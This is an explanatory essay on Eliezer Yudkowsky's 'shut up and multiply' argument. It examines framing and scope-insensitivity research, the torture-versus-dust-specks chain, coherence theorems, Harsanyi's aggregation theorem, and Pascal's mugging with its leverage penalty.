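# "Shut up and multiply": Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for trusting expected-value arithmetic over moral feeling

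## What did Yudkowsky tell people to do, and on what evidence?

"Shut up and multiply" is a rule for choosing between ways of helping people when nobody can be sure which will work. For each option, the chooser multiplies the number of lives it could save by the probability that it saves them, then takes the option with the largest product, even if another feels better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, made the case for the rule in two January 2008 posts, "Circular Altruism" and "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'". Both appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of the blog.

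The expected value of a choice is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability, so a 50% chance of saving ten people has an expected value of five lives. A bare count is often a poor measure of how much an outcome matters, since a second million dollars does less for most people than the first. Economists therefore use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Yudkowsky uses expected value and expected utility interchangeably when lives are at stake, because he holds that the five-hundredth person rescued counts for as much as the first.

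### The rescue example

In "Circular Altruism" and its 2015 book version, *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky describes a disease, monster or war that is killing people, with resources for only one of two plans. The first saves 400 lives with certainty. The second has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky writes that most people choose the first plan, and he thinks them foolish because the second saves 450 lives on average (90% of 500).

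His assumption about marginal utility would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. Suppose each of the first 400 lives counts for 1 and each of the other 100 for some smaller number x. The sure plan is then worth 400, and the gamble is worth 0.9 × (400 + 100x), or 360 + 90x, which is larger whenever x is above 4/9. So a person who maximises expected utility can defend the sure plan only by valuing each of the last 100 lives at less than half as much as each of the first 400.

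Yudkowsky then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Under the first plan, 100 people certainly die. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that no one dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. With this wording, he writes, a majority take the gamble. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes regardless of how people describe them, so whichever plan scores higher under one wording must score higher under the other. Someone who switches has no settled view of which plan is better, and at least one of their two answers is wrong by their own standards, though the switch alone isn't enough to tell which.

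The two wordings of his example match only if exactly 500 people are at risk. The first wording leaves that number out, and adding it would fix the example. If 1,000 people were in danger, the sure plan would leave 600 dead and the gamble at least 500, and neither plan would offer a 90% chance that everyone survives. A reader who pictured a large epidemic in the first version, and who gives special weight to everyone surviving, could choose saving 400 for certain there and the gamble in the second version without contradiction.

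The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had run the experiment long before, with the number at risk stated, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia short classroom questionnaires about an unusual disease that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A separate group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die with a two-in-three chance that 600 would, and only 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

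Unlike Yudkowsky's options, their two programs save the same number of people on average, 200, so neither choice is a mistake in arithmetic. People err only by switching programs when the wording changes. The experiment is good evidence that wording affects people's choices, but not that most people would give up 50 expected lives for certainty, which Yudkowsky asserts without citing a study.

Another of their results is closer to Yudkowsky's example, and it counts against the idea that describing outcomes as deaths makes people reason better. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble would lose 80 lives on average. People who gamble to avoid a certain loss aren't multiplying either. In Yudkowsky's example they choose the better plan because the wording happens to push them toward it.

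Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their model of how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss feels smaller than the last. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. The wording sets the reference point, which is "nobody saved" in one version and "nobody dead" in the other.

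A further experiment, with money, makes it hard to argue in general that certainty has a value of its own which the arithmetic misses. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the sums already added up, they all picked the better one.

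### Insensitivity to numbers

In the second post, Yudkowsky adds research on scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a benefit nearly the same no matter how many people or things it covers. He briefly mentions findings that people value protecting all 57 of Ontario's wilderness areas only 28% more than protecting one, and that they will pay no more to save 50,000 lives than to save 5,000.

The first of these mistakenly combines two studies. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) credits the 28% figure to McFadden and Leonard, who questioned residents of four western American states about the 57 wilderness areas in those states. The Ontario example comes from a different survey, in which Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all the province's polluted lakes than to clean up those in one region. The mistake doesn't weaken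 Yudkowsky's point, because both surveys had similar results, as did a better-known survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. In that survey, separate groups said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Baron and Greene found that varying the number of human lives saved by a factor of ten had no effect on what people would pay.

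Kahneman and colleagues think that people answer such questions by imagining a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and putting a price on how it makes them feel. The number of birds does not affect this image. The researchers reject the usual economic explanations. The sums are too small for respondents to have reached the limit of their budgets. They also find it implausible that a few clean lakes would satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes, since people would then care little whether the rest were polluted.

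The insensitivity isn't total, and economists were disputing its extent when Kahneman and colleagues wrote. In one study of chlorinated drinking water, a risk 600 times as large raised the average payment about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. People also respond more to quantity when they see several quantities in succession, because they can compare them. But they add size to their feeling about the typical case when the logic of the problem calls for multiplying, so Yudkowsky's complaint that "the brain doesn't goddamn multiply" is close to the literal finding.

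The worst case Yudkowsky had heard of was an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more toward treating one sick child than toward treating a group of eight, though the total cost was the same. He quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic's description of it, and the book version of the second post gives the source as Slovic's 2007 article "Numbed by Numbers". Yudkowsky concedes that someone could see this as a moral insight, that one child's good fortune loses value when other children share it. But he points out that the world already has billions of other children, and asks how one more happy child could make things better and seven more after that make them somewhat worse.

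Each student read about either one child or a group of eight, though Slovic's summary could leave the impression that donors saw both and picked the one. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, randomly assigned 247 students at the Hebrew University to different versions of a story. Treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, whether for one child or for eight. When the story gave names, ages and a picture, students offered an average of 83.90 shekels for a single child and 43.48 for the group. Without those details, the averages were 47.17 and 44.11, with no real difference between them. In a later experiment with real money, 78 students could give from the ten shekels they had just earned or add more of their own. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one pictured child and 3.22 for eight.

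This part of the evidence has held up worst. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found the preference for the single victim among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whose culture is more collectivist. FORRT, an open-research network that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the original work, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, in its entry on *The “identified victim” effect*, and marks it as failed. That team kept 1,835 American participants, compared with 112 in the original experiment, and found no sign that people offered more for one identified child than for eight, or more for identified children than for anonymous ones. In the wider literature on identified victims, a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping.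 When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias in 2023, the correlation fell to 0.002.

So Yudkowsky loses his most vivid evidence but keeps the milder finding of scope insensitivity. The Americans in the replication offered about as much for one child as for eight, even though the same total would have saved eight times as many lives. This result also deserves some caution, because participants could pledge at most five imaginary dollars and many pledged all five, which left them little room to give more to the larger group.

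### Sacred values

People also divide values into "sacred" ones, such as human life, and ordinary ones, such as money. Yudkowsky reports that they become indignant when somebody proposes trading one for the other, and sometimes want to punish that person. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, a research review by Caviola and Greene, reports that people are also reluctant to trade lives against lives. They tend to find it cold or even unfair to let two people die to save three others, and they would rather split a donation across several causes even if that helps fewer people.

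Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a story about a government agency that received a report recommending a project based on its cost per life saved. The agency rejected the report, saying that one can't put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no citation to hand, so the story is weak evidence.

Yudkowsky explains with some sympathy why people talk this way. An unconditional rule sounds more trustworthy than one with exceptions, which sounds open to negotiation. If the law left a loophole for torture, he writes, the government would drive a truck through it. But he denies that people actually put life above everything else, since the same people accept small risks to save money when they drive an extra mile to save $10 or buy the cheapest health insurance. And if one value had absolute priority, the lower one would never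 decide anything, because every choice has some tiny effect on the higher one. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig: if Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave strict priority to their First Law, against harming humans, they would never show any sign of obeying the other two.

The driving example shows that people accept small risks to themselves in exchange for other benefits, which is a little less than Yudkowsky wants it to prove. As one reader objected in the comments, a person can do that and still favour a flat rule against trading other people's lives for money, because anyone with the power to make such trades would abuse it.

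### What the second post claims

Yudkowsky wrote the second post to answer Paul Gowder, a critic who had pointed out that the case for "utilitarianism" rests on intuition just as much as the case against it. Utilitarianism is, roughly, the view that one should make the lives of all sentient beings go as well as possible. Yudkowsky fully concedes Gowder's point. He replies that there is nothing else to argue from, and that even the basic rules of logic are intuitions that still look good after long inspection. A mind stripped of all its intuitions, he says, would be a rock. But people also have intuitions about how to settle conflicts between their intuitions, and someone who refuses to use those will keep returning to the same conflicts. On this view, morality consists of using some intuitions to correct others.

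Yudkowsky distinguishes questions about ends from questions about means. He thinks our intuitions about ends are open to argument and our intuitions about means are "frankly messed up". He bases his judgement about means on the experiments on framing and scope.

He also complained that Gowder had not said what he meant by "utilitarianism", and listed seven things it might mean.

| Thesis | Yudkowsky's verdict |
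|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right. | Not sure about the phrasing |
| 2. Whether an action deserves praise depends on justified expectations of good consequences. | True, he supposes, but nobody should worry about being praiseworthy |
| 3. A consequence weighs in proportion to its probability, so a 50% chance of something bad weighs exactly half as much. | Accepts |
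| 4. Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function. | Does not accept |
| 5. Two harmful events are worse than one. | Accepts |
| 6. Two independent occurrences of a harm, to different people, are exactly twice as bad as one. | Accepts |
| 7. For any two harms, one much worse than the other, there is some chance of the worse one so small that running it beats suffering the lesser one for certain. | Accepts |

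The rescue example depends on theses 3 and 6. Under thesis 6, 500 deaths are exactly five times as bad as 100. Under thesis 3, a one-in-ten chance of 500 deaths counts as 50 expected deaths, compared with 100 certain ones. Thesis 5, which hardly anyone would dispute, isn't enough, because it establishes only that 500 deaths are worse than 100, not how much worse. A critic of the rule therefore has to challenge thesis 3 or 6.

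Yudkowsky doesn't say in the post why he refuses thesis 4. The refusal fits the rest of what he says about where the rule applies, though it may seem odd from someone who tells people to maximise. Thesis 7 is milder than it may sound. It concerns small risks that one may run, and people accept it whenever they sneeze and don't call a doctor. It leaves open whether a tiny chance of a huge benefit should govern a person's choices, a worry Yudkowsky had raised in 2007 with the puzzle he named Pascal's mugging.

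Yudkowsky limits the rule to quantities and probabilities. He accepts that the value of a single thing, such as music, can be complicated. He would rather people composed music than machine-learning algorithms without feelings did, so that someone has the joy of composing, and he accepts that its value may be deeper than he knows. But he wants no further complication when the question is how many or how likely. "Where music is concerned, I care about the journey," he writes. "When lives are at stake, I shut up and multiply." He calls himself a utilitarian only when what he is doing matters overwhelmingly more than his feelings about it, which he says is most of the time.

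### The 2015 revision

When the posts became chapters of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, Yudkowsky left the second nearly as it was but changed the first, "Circular Altruism", a good deal and retitled it *Feeling Moral*. He kept the rescue example but replaced the one after it. In the original post, he had asked whether one person should suffer 50 years of torture to spare a googolplex of people a speck of dust in the eye. A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. In the book, the choice is between preventing a googolplex of hiccups and preventing one person's slow death by "sadistic mutant sharks".

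He also added choices that readers might actually face: whether to spend $50 on a console game or give it to charity, and whether to raise $700,000 for a single bone marrow transplant or spend it on mosquito nets and prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 a child. The book version is more palatable but offers less argument. In 2008 Yudkowsky led the reader from the torture to the dust specks through a long series of small trades, whereas in 2015 he simply states that anyone who gives a hiccup any negative value must, to be coherent, agree that enough hiccups would outweigh the sharks.

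## Does wanting to save more lives commit you to multiplying?

The long series of small trades that Yudkowsky cut from the book was his main argument for aggregation, which means adding harms or benefits to different people into one total. It grew out of a question he asked readers in "Torture vs. Dust Specks", a post from 30 October 2007. As the least bad thing that could happen to a person, he chose a speck of dust that irritates the eye for a fraction of a second before a blink removes it. He asked whether it would be better for one person to suffer 50 years of torture or for 3^^^3 people to get a speck each.

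The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Hanson thought torture was obviously the right choice, but most people chose the specks. Some objected that the specks would kill a few people who were driving. But the puzzle concerns only the irritation, and deadly side effects would make it a different and easier question. LessWrong's reference page *Shut Up and Multiply* describes this use of the slogan as contentious.

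### The chain from torture to specks

In "Circular Altruism" Yudkowsky lowers the number of specks to a googolplex. He starts by expecting everyone to accept that torturing a googol people (10^100) for 50 years less one second is worse than torturing one person for 50 years. It is worse still to torture a googol squared people (10^200) for very slightly less time than that. Each further step slightly reduces what each victim suffers and multiplies the number of victims by a googol. The last step goes from two specks each for a googolplex divided by a googol people to one speck each for a googolplex people.

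If every step makes things worse, the specks at the end are worse than the torture at the start. Someone who agrees that every step makes things worse but still prefers the specks has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get the driver anywhere.

A googolplex is large enough for this. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so removing one second per step and multiplying the victims by a googol each time ends with about 10^(1.6 × 10^11) people, each suffering for a moment. A googolplex, or 10^(10^100), allows 10^98 such multiplications, so almost all of them remain for gradually reducing a moment of torture to a speck. If each step needs more than a googol times as many victims, the chain still works with a larger final number.

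The argument has three premises:

- Each step makes things worse.
- "Worse than" is transitive, so if B is worse than A, and C is worse than B, then C is worse than A.
- A finite number of steps leads from the torture to the speck.

The last premise is easy to grant for duration, because 50 years contains a finite number of seconds. For intensity, it assumes that the steps don't have to keep shrinking as the pain approaches a level it never passes. Most critics have instead denied that every step makes things worse, or that "worse than" is transitive.

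### Is torture a different kind of harm?

Many commenters answered that torture and specks are such different harms that no number of specks can outweigh the torture. On this view, a threshold lies somewhere between them, and the chain fails at the step that crosses it.

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends the chain argument. A commenter replied that a trillion radio waves can't knock an electron loose the way a single gamma ray can, and that dust and agony likewise activate different nerve fibres. This shows that a trillion specks never produce agony in anybody, but the chain argument doesn't require that they do. The argument is about whether mild harms to very many people can together be worse than agony for one, and facts about a single nervous system don't settle that.

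Yudkowsky added a note to "Circular Altruism" endorsing a reply by a commenter called Unknown. Unknown granted that someone who adds up harms also has to accept an odd boundary, since some exact number of specks must be as bad as the torture, but one speck more or less makes almost no difference. By contrast, if pain of 1,525,123 degrees on some scale were different in kind from pain of 1,525,122, it would be better for a trillion people to suffer the slightly lower pain for a trillion years than for one person to suffer the slightly higher pain for one year.

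Another commenter suggested putting the threshold where pain becomes unbearable. That works for the case of a trillion years, because pain just below the threshold would become unbearable if it went on long enough, but not for the case of a trillion people, who could each suffer for only a few minutes.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a threshold harder to defend by varying duration as well as intensity. The argument starts with ten minutes of pain just above the threshold. Each step shortens the pain by a second and multiplies the number of victims by 100,000, until a vast number of people suffer for one second each. The last step gives each of them ten minutes of pain just below the threshold instead. If every step makes things worse, enough of the milder pain is worse than the original pain, which the threshold was meant to rule out. So a believer in the threshold has to say either that shortening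 the pain by one second can make up for 100,000 times as many victims, or that one second of pain can be worse than ten minutes of pain that feels almost the same.

Some defenders say the threshold is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap. This may explain why nobody can name the step that fails. But if "worse than" is transitive and the specks are better than the torture, at least one step still has to fail.

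A critic could also let each extra victim count for less, so that the total badness approaches a ceiling. Suppose that torturing n people for t seconds has a badness of t × (1 − 1/2^n). Torturing one person for 50 years scores about 0.79 billion. Torturing a googol people for one second less scores about 1.58 billion, so the formula rightly ranks it as worse. But torturing a googol squared people for two seconds less than 50 years scores one point lower than torturing the googol, so the formula ranks it as better. Any ceiling that keeps the specks below the torture must give a result like this at some step between the two.

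Yudkowsky argues separately against ranking one value strictly above another, partly because the lower value would never decide anything. "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'" adds that thinking takes time and effort that could go to the higher value, so anyone who gives the lower one any thought is already trading between them. A commenter on the 2007 post gave a good example of such a trade, pointing out that people blink to keep dust out of their eyes even though an extra blink must raise their chance of falling into the hands of a sadist by more than one in 3^^^3.

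A believer in strict ranking could reply that such tiny risks don't count. Bentham's Bulldog answers with an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Someone must choose between sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe and taking a one-in-N chance of preventing a torture, where N is unimaginably large. A person who ignores tiny risks will spare the toes. If the same choice comes up independently in ten times N distant galaxies, and sparing the toes is better in each, then it seems better to spare them in all. But doing so almost certainly allows at least one torture that the other policy would have prevented. The argument assumes that what is better in each place is better overall, which a critic of aggregation may not accept.

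### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used chains of this kind in the 1990s to argue against transitivity. In his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin developed the explanation that the considerations that matter can depend on which two outcomes one is comparing. If two tortures differ by a second, the number of victims decides which outcome is worse, but if the choice is between torture and dust specks, severity decides, regardless of how many people are affected. Each judgement can then be correct even though no single ranking of the outcomes fits them all.

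The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They would end up back with B, three cents poorer. They could avoid this by refusing a trade once they saw where it led, but Bentham's Bulldog points out that whether they swap B for A would then depend on past trades or future offers as well as on A and B. This may not trouble a follower of Temkin, who already thinks that the reasons for a choice vary with the alternatives.

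Giving up transitivity still leaves the critic with the sharp boundary that made thresholds hard to believe, a point Bentham's Bulldog credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. Each stage of the chain can be compared directly with the single 50-year torture, without using transitivity. A googol people suffering for one second less is worse than that torture, but according to the critic, no number of specks is. So somewhere along the chain there must be two almost identical harms such that enough cases of one would be worse than the torture, but no number of cases of the other would be.

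The research on scope insensitivity gives good reason to distrust our feelings about a googolplex of people. A reader who finds a strange boundary easier to accept than 50 years of torture to prevent dust specks is relying on such a feeling.

Even if the chain argument succeeds, it doesn't show that 500 deaths are five times as bad as 100, which the rescue rule depends on. The argument requires only that a googol times as many victims outweigh a slight reduction in what each one suffers.

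### What coherence requires

Yudkowsky also appeals to theorems about coherent choice. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Independence requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change which one they prefer. Continuity requires that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

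Continuity rules out strict rankings by assumption. A person who puts lives strictly above money but is otherwise consistent violates continuity without becoming vulnerable to a money pump, so Yudkowsky needs his separate argument against such rankings.

The Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, is a common violation of independence. In the version Yudkowsky posted a few days before "Circular Altruism", people first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. They then choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. But the second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first, because 34% of 33/34 is 33%. No utility function over the sums of money therefore fits both answers.

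Yudkowsky turned this into a money pump. A draw gives the player a 34% chance of playing, and a switch determines which of the first two options they then receive. Before the draw, the player pays a penny to set the switch to the $27,000 gamble. If they win the draw, they pay another penny to set it back to the certain $24,000.

These results support maximising expected utility, but they don't require utility to be proportional to the number of lives saved. Suppose a rescuer's utility for saving n people is ln(1 + n), so each extra life adds less than the one before. In Yudkowsky's choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, this rescuer saves the 400.

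| Measure | 400 for certain | 90% chance of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 400 | 450 |
| Expected utility, ln(1 + n) | 5.99 | 5.59 |
| The same, counting 10,000 people already safe elsewhere | 9.250 | 9.254 |

The logarithmic rescuer is coherent. They would give the same answer whether Yudkowsky described the plans in terms of lives or deaths, and nobody could turn them into a money pump. They would even choose to save 269 people for certain over taking the gamble. This may seem a terrible way to value lives, but showing that it is wrong requires a moral premise about what each life is worth.

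### Where proportionality comes from

Yudkowsky supplies such a premise. He says that the value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many other people there are on the far side of the planet or the universe, so three lives are "one and one and one". If each life adds the same amount of utility, then utility is proportional to lives, and the plan with the most expected lives saved always has the highest expected utility. The logarithmic rescuer breaks this rule and, oddly, would switch to the gamble on learning that other people had already saved 10,000 strangers elsewhere, as the last row of the table shows.

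*Separate people have independent value*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a moral reason for adding lives in this way. Each person's well-being is a separate good that deserves its own concern, so five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one. The essay thus defends adding on the grounds that people are separate, whereas a familiar complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable parts of a total.

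A cautious critic could accept all this, including that saving 500 people is exactly 1.25 times as good as saving 400, and still prefer the sure plan because they think a 10% chance of saving nobody is too great a risk. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem helps to answer them. It assumes that each individual's preferences and the ranking made on behalf of the group all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the group ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Giving everyone equal weight also requires a premise of impartiality and some way to compare different people's utilities.

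A slightly stronger condition requires the group ranking to favour whatever everyone prefers. In the rescue example, if 500 people are in danger and the sure plan saves 400 of them chosen by lot, each person has an 80% chance of surviving under that plan and a 90% chance under the gamble. All 500 would want the gamble, and a rescuer who refused it out of caution would be overruling every person at risk. If everyone already knew who the 400 were, the gamble would lower each of those people's chances of survival by 10 percentage points and raise the chances of each of the other 100 by 90 points. With equal weights, the gamble would still save 50 more lives on average.

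Commenters on the 2007 post applied similar reasoning to the dust specks. They argued that if each of the 3^^^3 people would accept a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture to avoid a guaranteed speck, they would all prefer a lottery in which exactly one of them is tortured.

Harsanyi's premises can be disputed, especially the one that applies independence to the group ranking. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it leaves no room for fairness. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to one of them, but a weighted sum makes the two procedures equally good. Others would say that the person who loses the torture lottery still has a complaint, however unlikely they were to lose.

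### Choosing once and choosing often

Several commenters objected that an expected value is an average over many trials, whereas a rescuer who gambles once will save either 500 people or nobody, never 450. Yudkowsky replied that the long run is only an aid to intuition, and that the right answer is the same in the short run. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do apply to single gambles. But the right choice for one gamble is guaranteed to match the right choice for many only if utility is proportional to lives saved. A rescuer with logarithmic utility takes the sure plan when choosing once, but would rather commit to a hundred gambles than to a hundred sure plans.

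So even this rescuer has a practical reason to multiply when the choice is repeated. Choosing the sure plan a hundred times saves 40,000 people, while taking a hundred independent gambles saves 45,000 on average, with less than one chance in a thousand of saving fewer than 40,000. Few people will face a hundred such choices, but many people each face a few. Yudkowsky similarly argues that five $20 gifts that each save 5,000 people do less good than one $100 gift that saves 50,000, whether one person makes such choices or ten people do.

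This support disappears when one choice matters more than all the others together, as it would if those 500 were the last people on Earth. It also disappears when the chance of success is so small that nobody could expect to see a success, however often people tried.

### Why not divide?

In his February 2010 LessWrong post "Shut Up and Divide?", the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why people should scale their concern up from one person instead of down from the many. In the survey about drowning birds, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, or four cents a bird, and multiplying gives $8,000 for 200,000. But they offered $88 to save 200,000, and dividing gives 88 cents for 2,000. Both sets of prices are coherent and proportional to the number of birds, and both start from feelings that people have.

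Dai observed that each method seemed to have worked on the person using it. Yudkowsky had devoted his life to helping humanity, and Dai had learned to ignore the news about Amanda Knox, an American student whose murder trial in Italy drew huge attention. Dai has since explained that he isn't recommending division and thinks the symmetry between the two methods should leave people uncertain.

One reply is that feelings about a single person are more reliable, because we can picture one person's suffering but not a million people's. Dai answers that small-scale feelings also include indifference to strangers and hostility to outsiders, and that how much we care about someone depends mostly on their relationship to us. Another reply is that many people wish they cared more about strangers, while hardly anyone wishes they cared less. This seems a better reason for multiplying, but it depends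 on what people want on reflection, and Dai doubts that most would choose to care more about humanity than about their own family and friends.

Dai's question doesn't affect the rescue example. The gamble saves more lives on average, so it has the higher expected value whatever positive value a life has. The question matters when lives are weighed against something else, as in Yudkowsky's later example of spending $50 on a console game or giving it to charity. That choice depends on how much a stranger's life is worth to the person with the $50, which multiplication can't determine.

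## Should the arithmetic be followed when the chance is tiny and the stakes are vast?

If every life adds the same value and a chance counts in proportion to its size, a chance p of saving n lives is worth p × n lives. It beats saving one life for certain whenever n is larger than 1/p, however small p is. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen imagines a charity with one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 people. A donor who multiplies must prefer it to a charity that will certainly save one person, because it saves ten people on average, even though it will almost certainly save nobody and the person the other charity would have saved will die.

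Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, a large enough prize makes the long shot better. The seventh thesis Yudkowsky accepted in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* is much weaker. It keeps the two harms fixed and lets the probability shrink, whereas fanaticism keeps the probability fixed and lets the stakes grow. Someone who thinks nothing can be more than a trillion times as bad as a cold can accept the thesis and reject fanaticism. But Yudkowsky's theses about proportional probabilities and adding up harms lead to fanaticism about harms. They imply that a one-in-a-billion risk of two billion deaths is worse than one certain death, and the same reasoning works for any probability.

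### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had already described a case in which he would not follow the arithmetic. In *Pascal's Mugging*, posted in October 2007, three months before the slogan, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. One reply to Pascal is that other gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel. The mugger's stakes are finite, so they cancel only if the probabilities balance exactly.

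The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the calculation depends on how small the chance is that he isn't. Yudkowsky starts from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. If the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis is k bits long, the hypothesis has a probability of about 2^-k before any evidence (its prior probability). A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million.

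That heavily penalizes complicated stories, but a short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose each extra arrow adds ten bits to the program. Going from 3^3 victims to 3^^3 then divides the probability by 1,024 and multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion. The next arrow divides the probability by 1,024 again but raises the number of victims to 3^^^3, the number used in the dust-speck puzzle. The mugger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the penalty.

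In a 2013 sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted not having made clear that the problem goes well beyond muggers. An action's expected utility is a sum over every hypothesis about what it might lead to. If utility can grow faster than probability shrinks, the terms keep getting larger and the sum never converges. Ordinary predictions don't have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1. Walking away from the mugger doesn't avoid it, since every action has some minuscule chance of affecting 3^^^^3 people. If the sums for two actions don't converge, comparing those sums can't show which action is better.

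Some commenters thought that paying was as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Yudkowsky later argued similarly that the two probabilities need not balance exactly, and that with stakes this large even the slightest imbalance determines the answer. One reader objected that anybody who pays will soon face many more such threats. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but someone who accepts the expected-value calculation would find a lifetime of payments trivial next to 3^^^^3 lives.

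Yudkowsky had no solution in 2007. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a great deal of computation, but that penalty would also favour the idea that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" to the mugger, he wrote. He worried more about an AI that would act on the calculation whatever the result than about people, who would laugh the mugger off.

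This fits awkwardly with the advice he gave three months later. He holds that intuitions can correct one another, so he is entitled to doubt a calculation whose result looks absurd. But the research on scope insensitivity counts at least as strongly against his own feeling about 3^^^^3.

### The leverage penalty

*Pascal's Muggle* takes up a suggestion from Robin Hanson. If one person's choice decides the fate of X people, very few people can be in that position compared with the X who are not. So before seeing any evidence, one should put the chance of being that person at roughly one in X. This leverage penalty makes the mugger's story less probable in proportion to the number of lives he mentions, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

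The obvious objection is that it seems to forbid belief however strong the evidence is. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives and, when his victim refuses, tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard. The victim still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence. No brain could receive that much, and it would always be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience. A few days later the victim, a physicist, rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, even though they fit all the data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth too much influence to be believable.

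Yudkowsky answers that the penalty is manageable when the stakes are no larger than the visible universe. He supposes that the galaxies within reach could support roughly 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and he allows a further factor of ten because several decisions can help to settle one fate. The prior probability of being among the few on whom all that life depends is then 10^12/10^80, or 10^-68. Since 2^226 is about 10^68, 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. The eyes send the brain around a million bits a second, so looking around a room provides enough evidence if hardly anyone elsewhere in the universe has the same experiences. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evidence would be weaker, and each person's likely influence smaller, if later civilisations ran vast numbers of simulations of early humans.

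Strong evidence can still justify paying the googolplex mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if he is honest than if he isn't. The probability that he is honest then rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex, and multiplying that by a googolplex lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives. The victim should now pay, and the same would be true if the mugger had named any other huge number.

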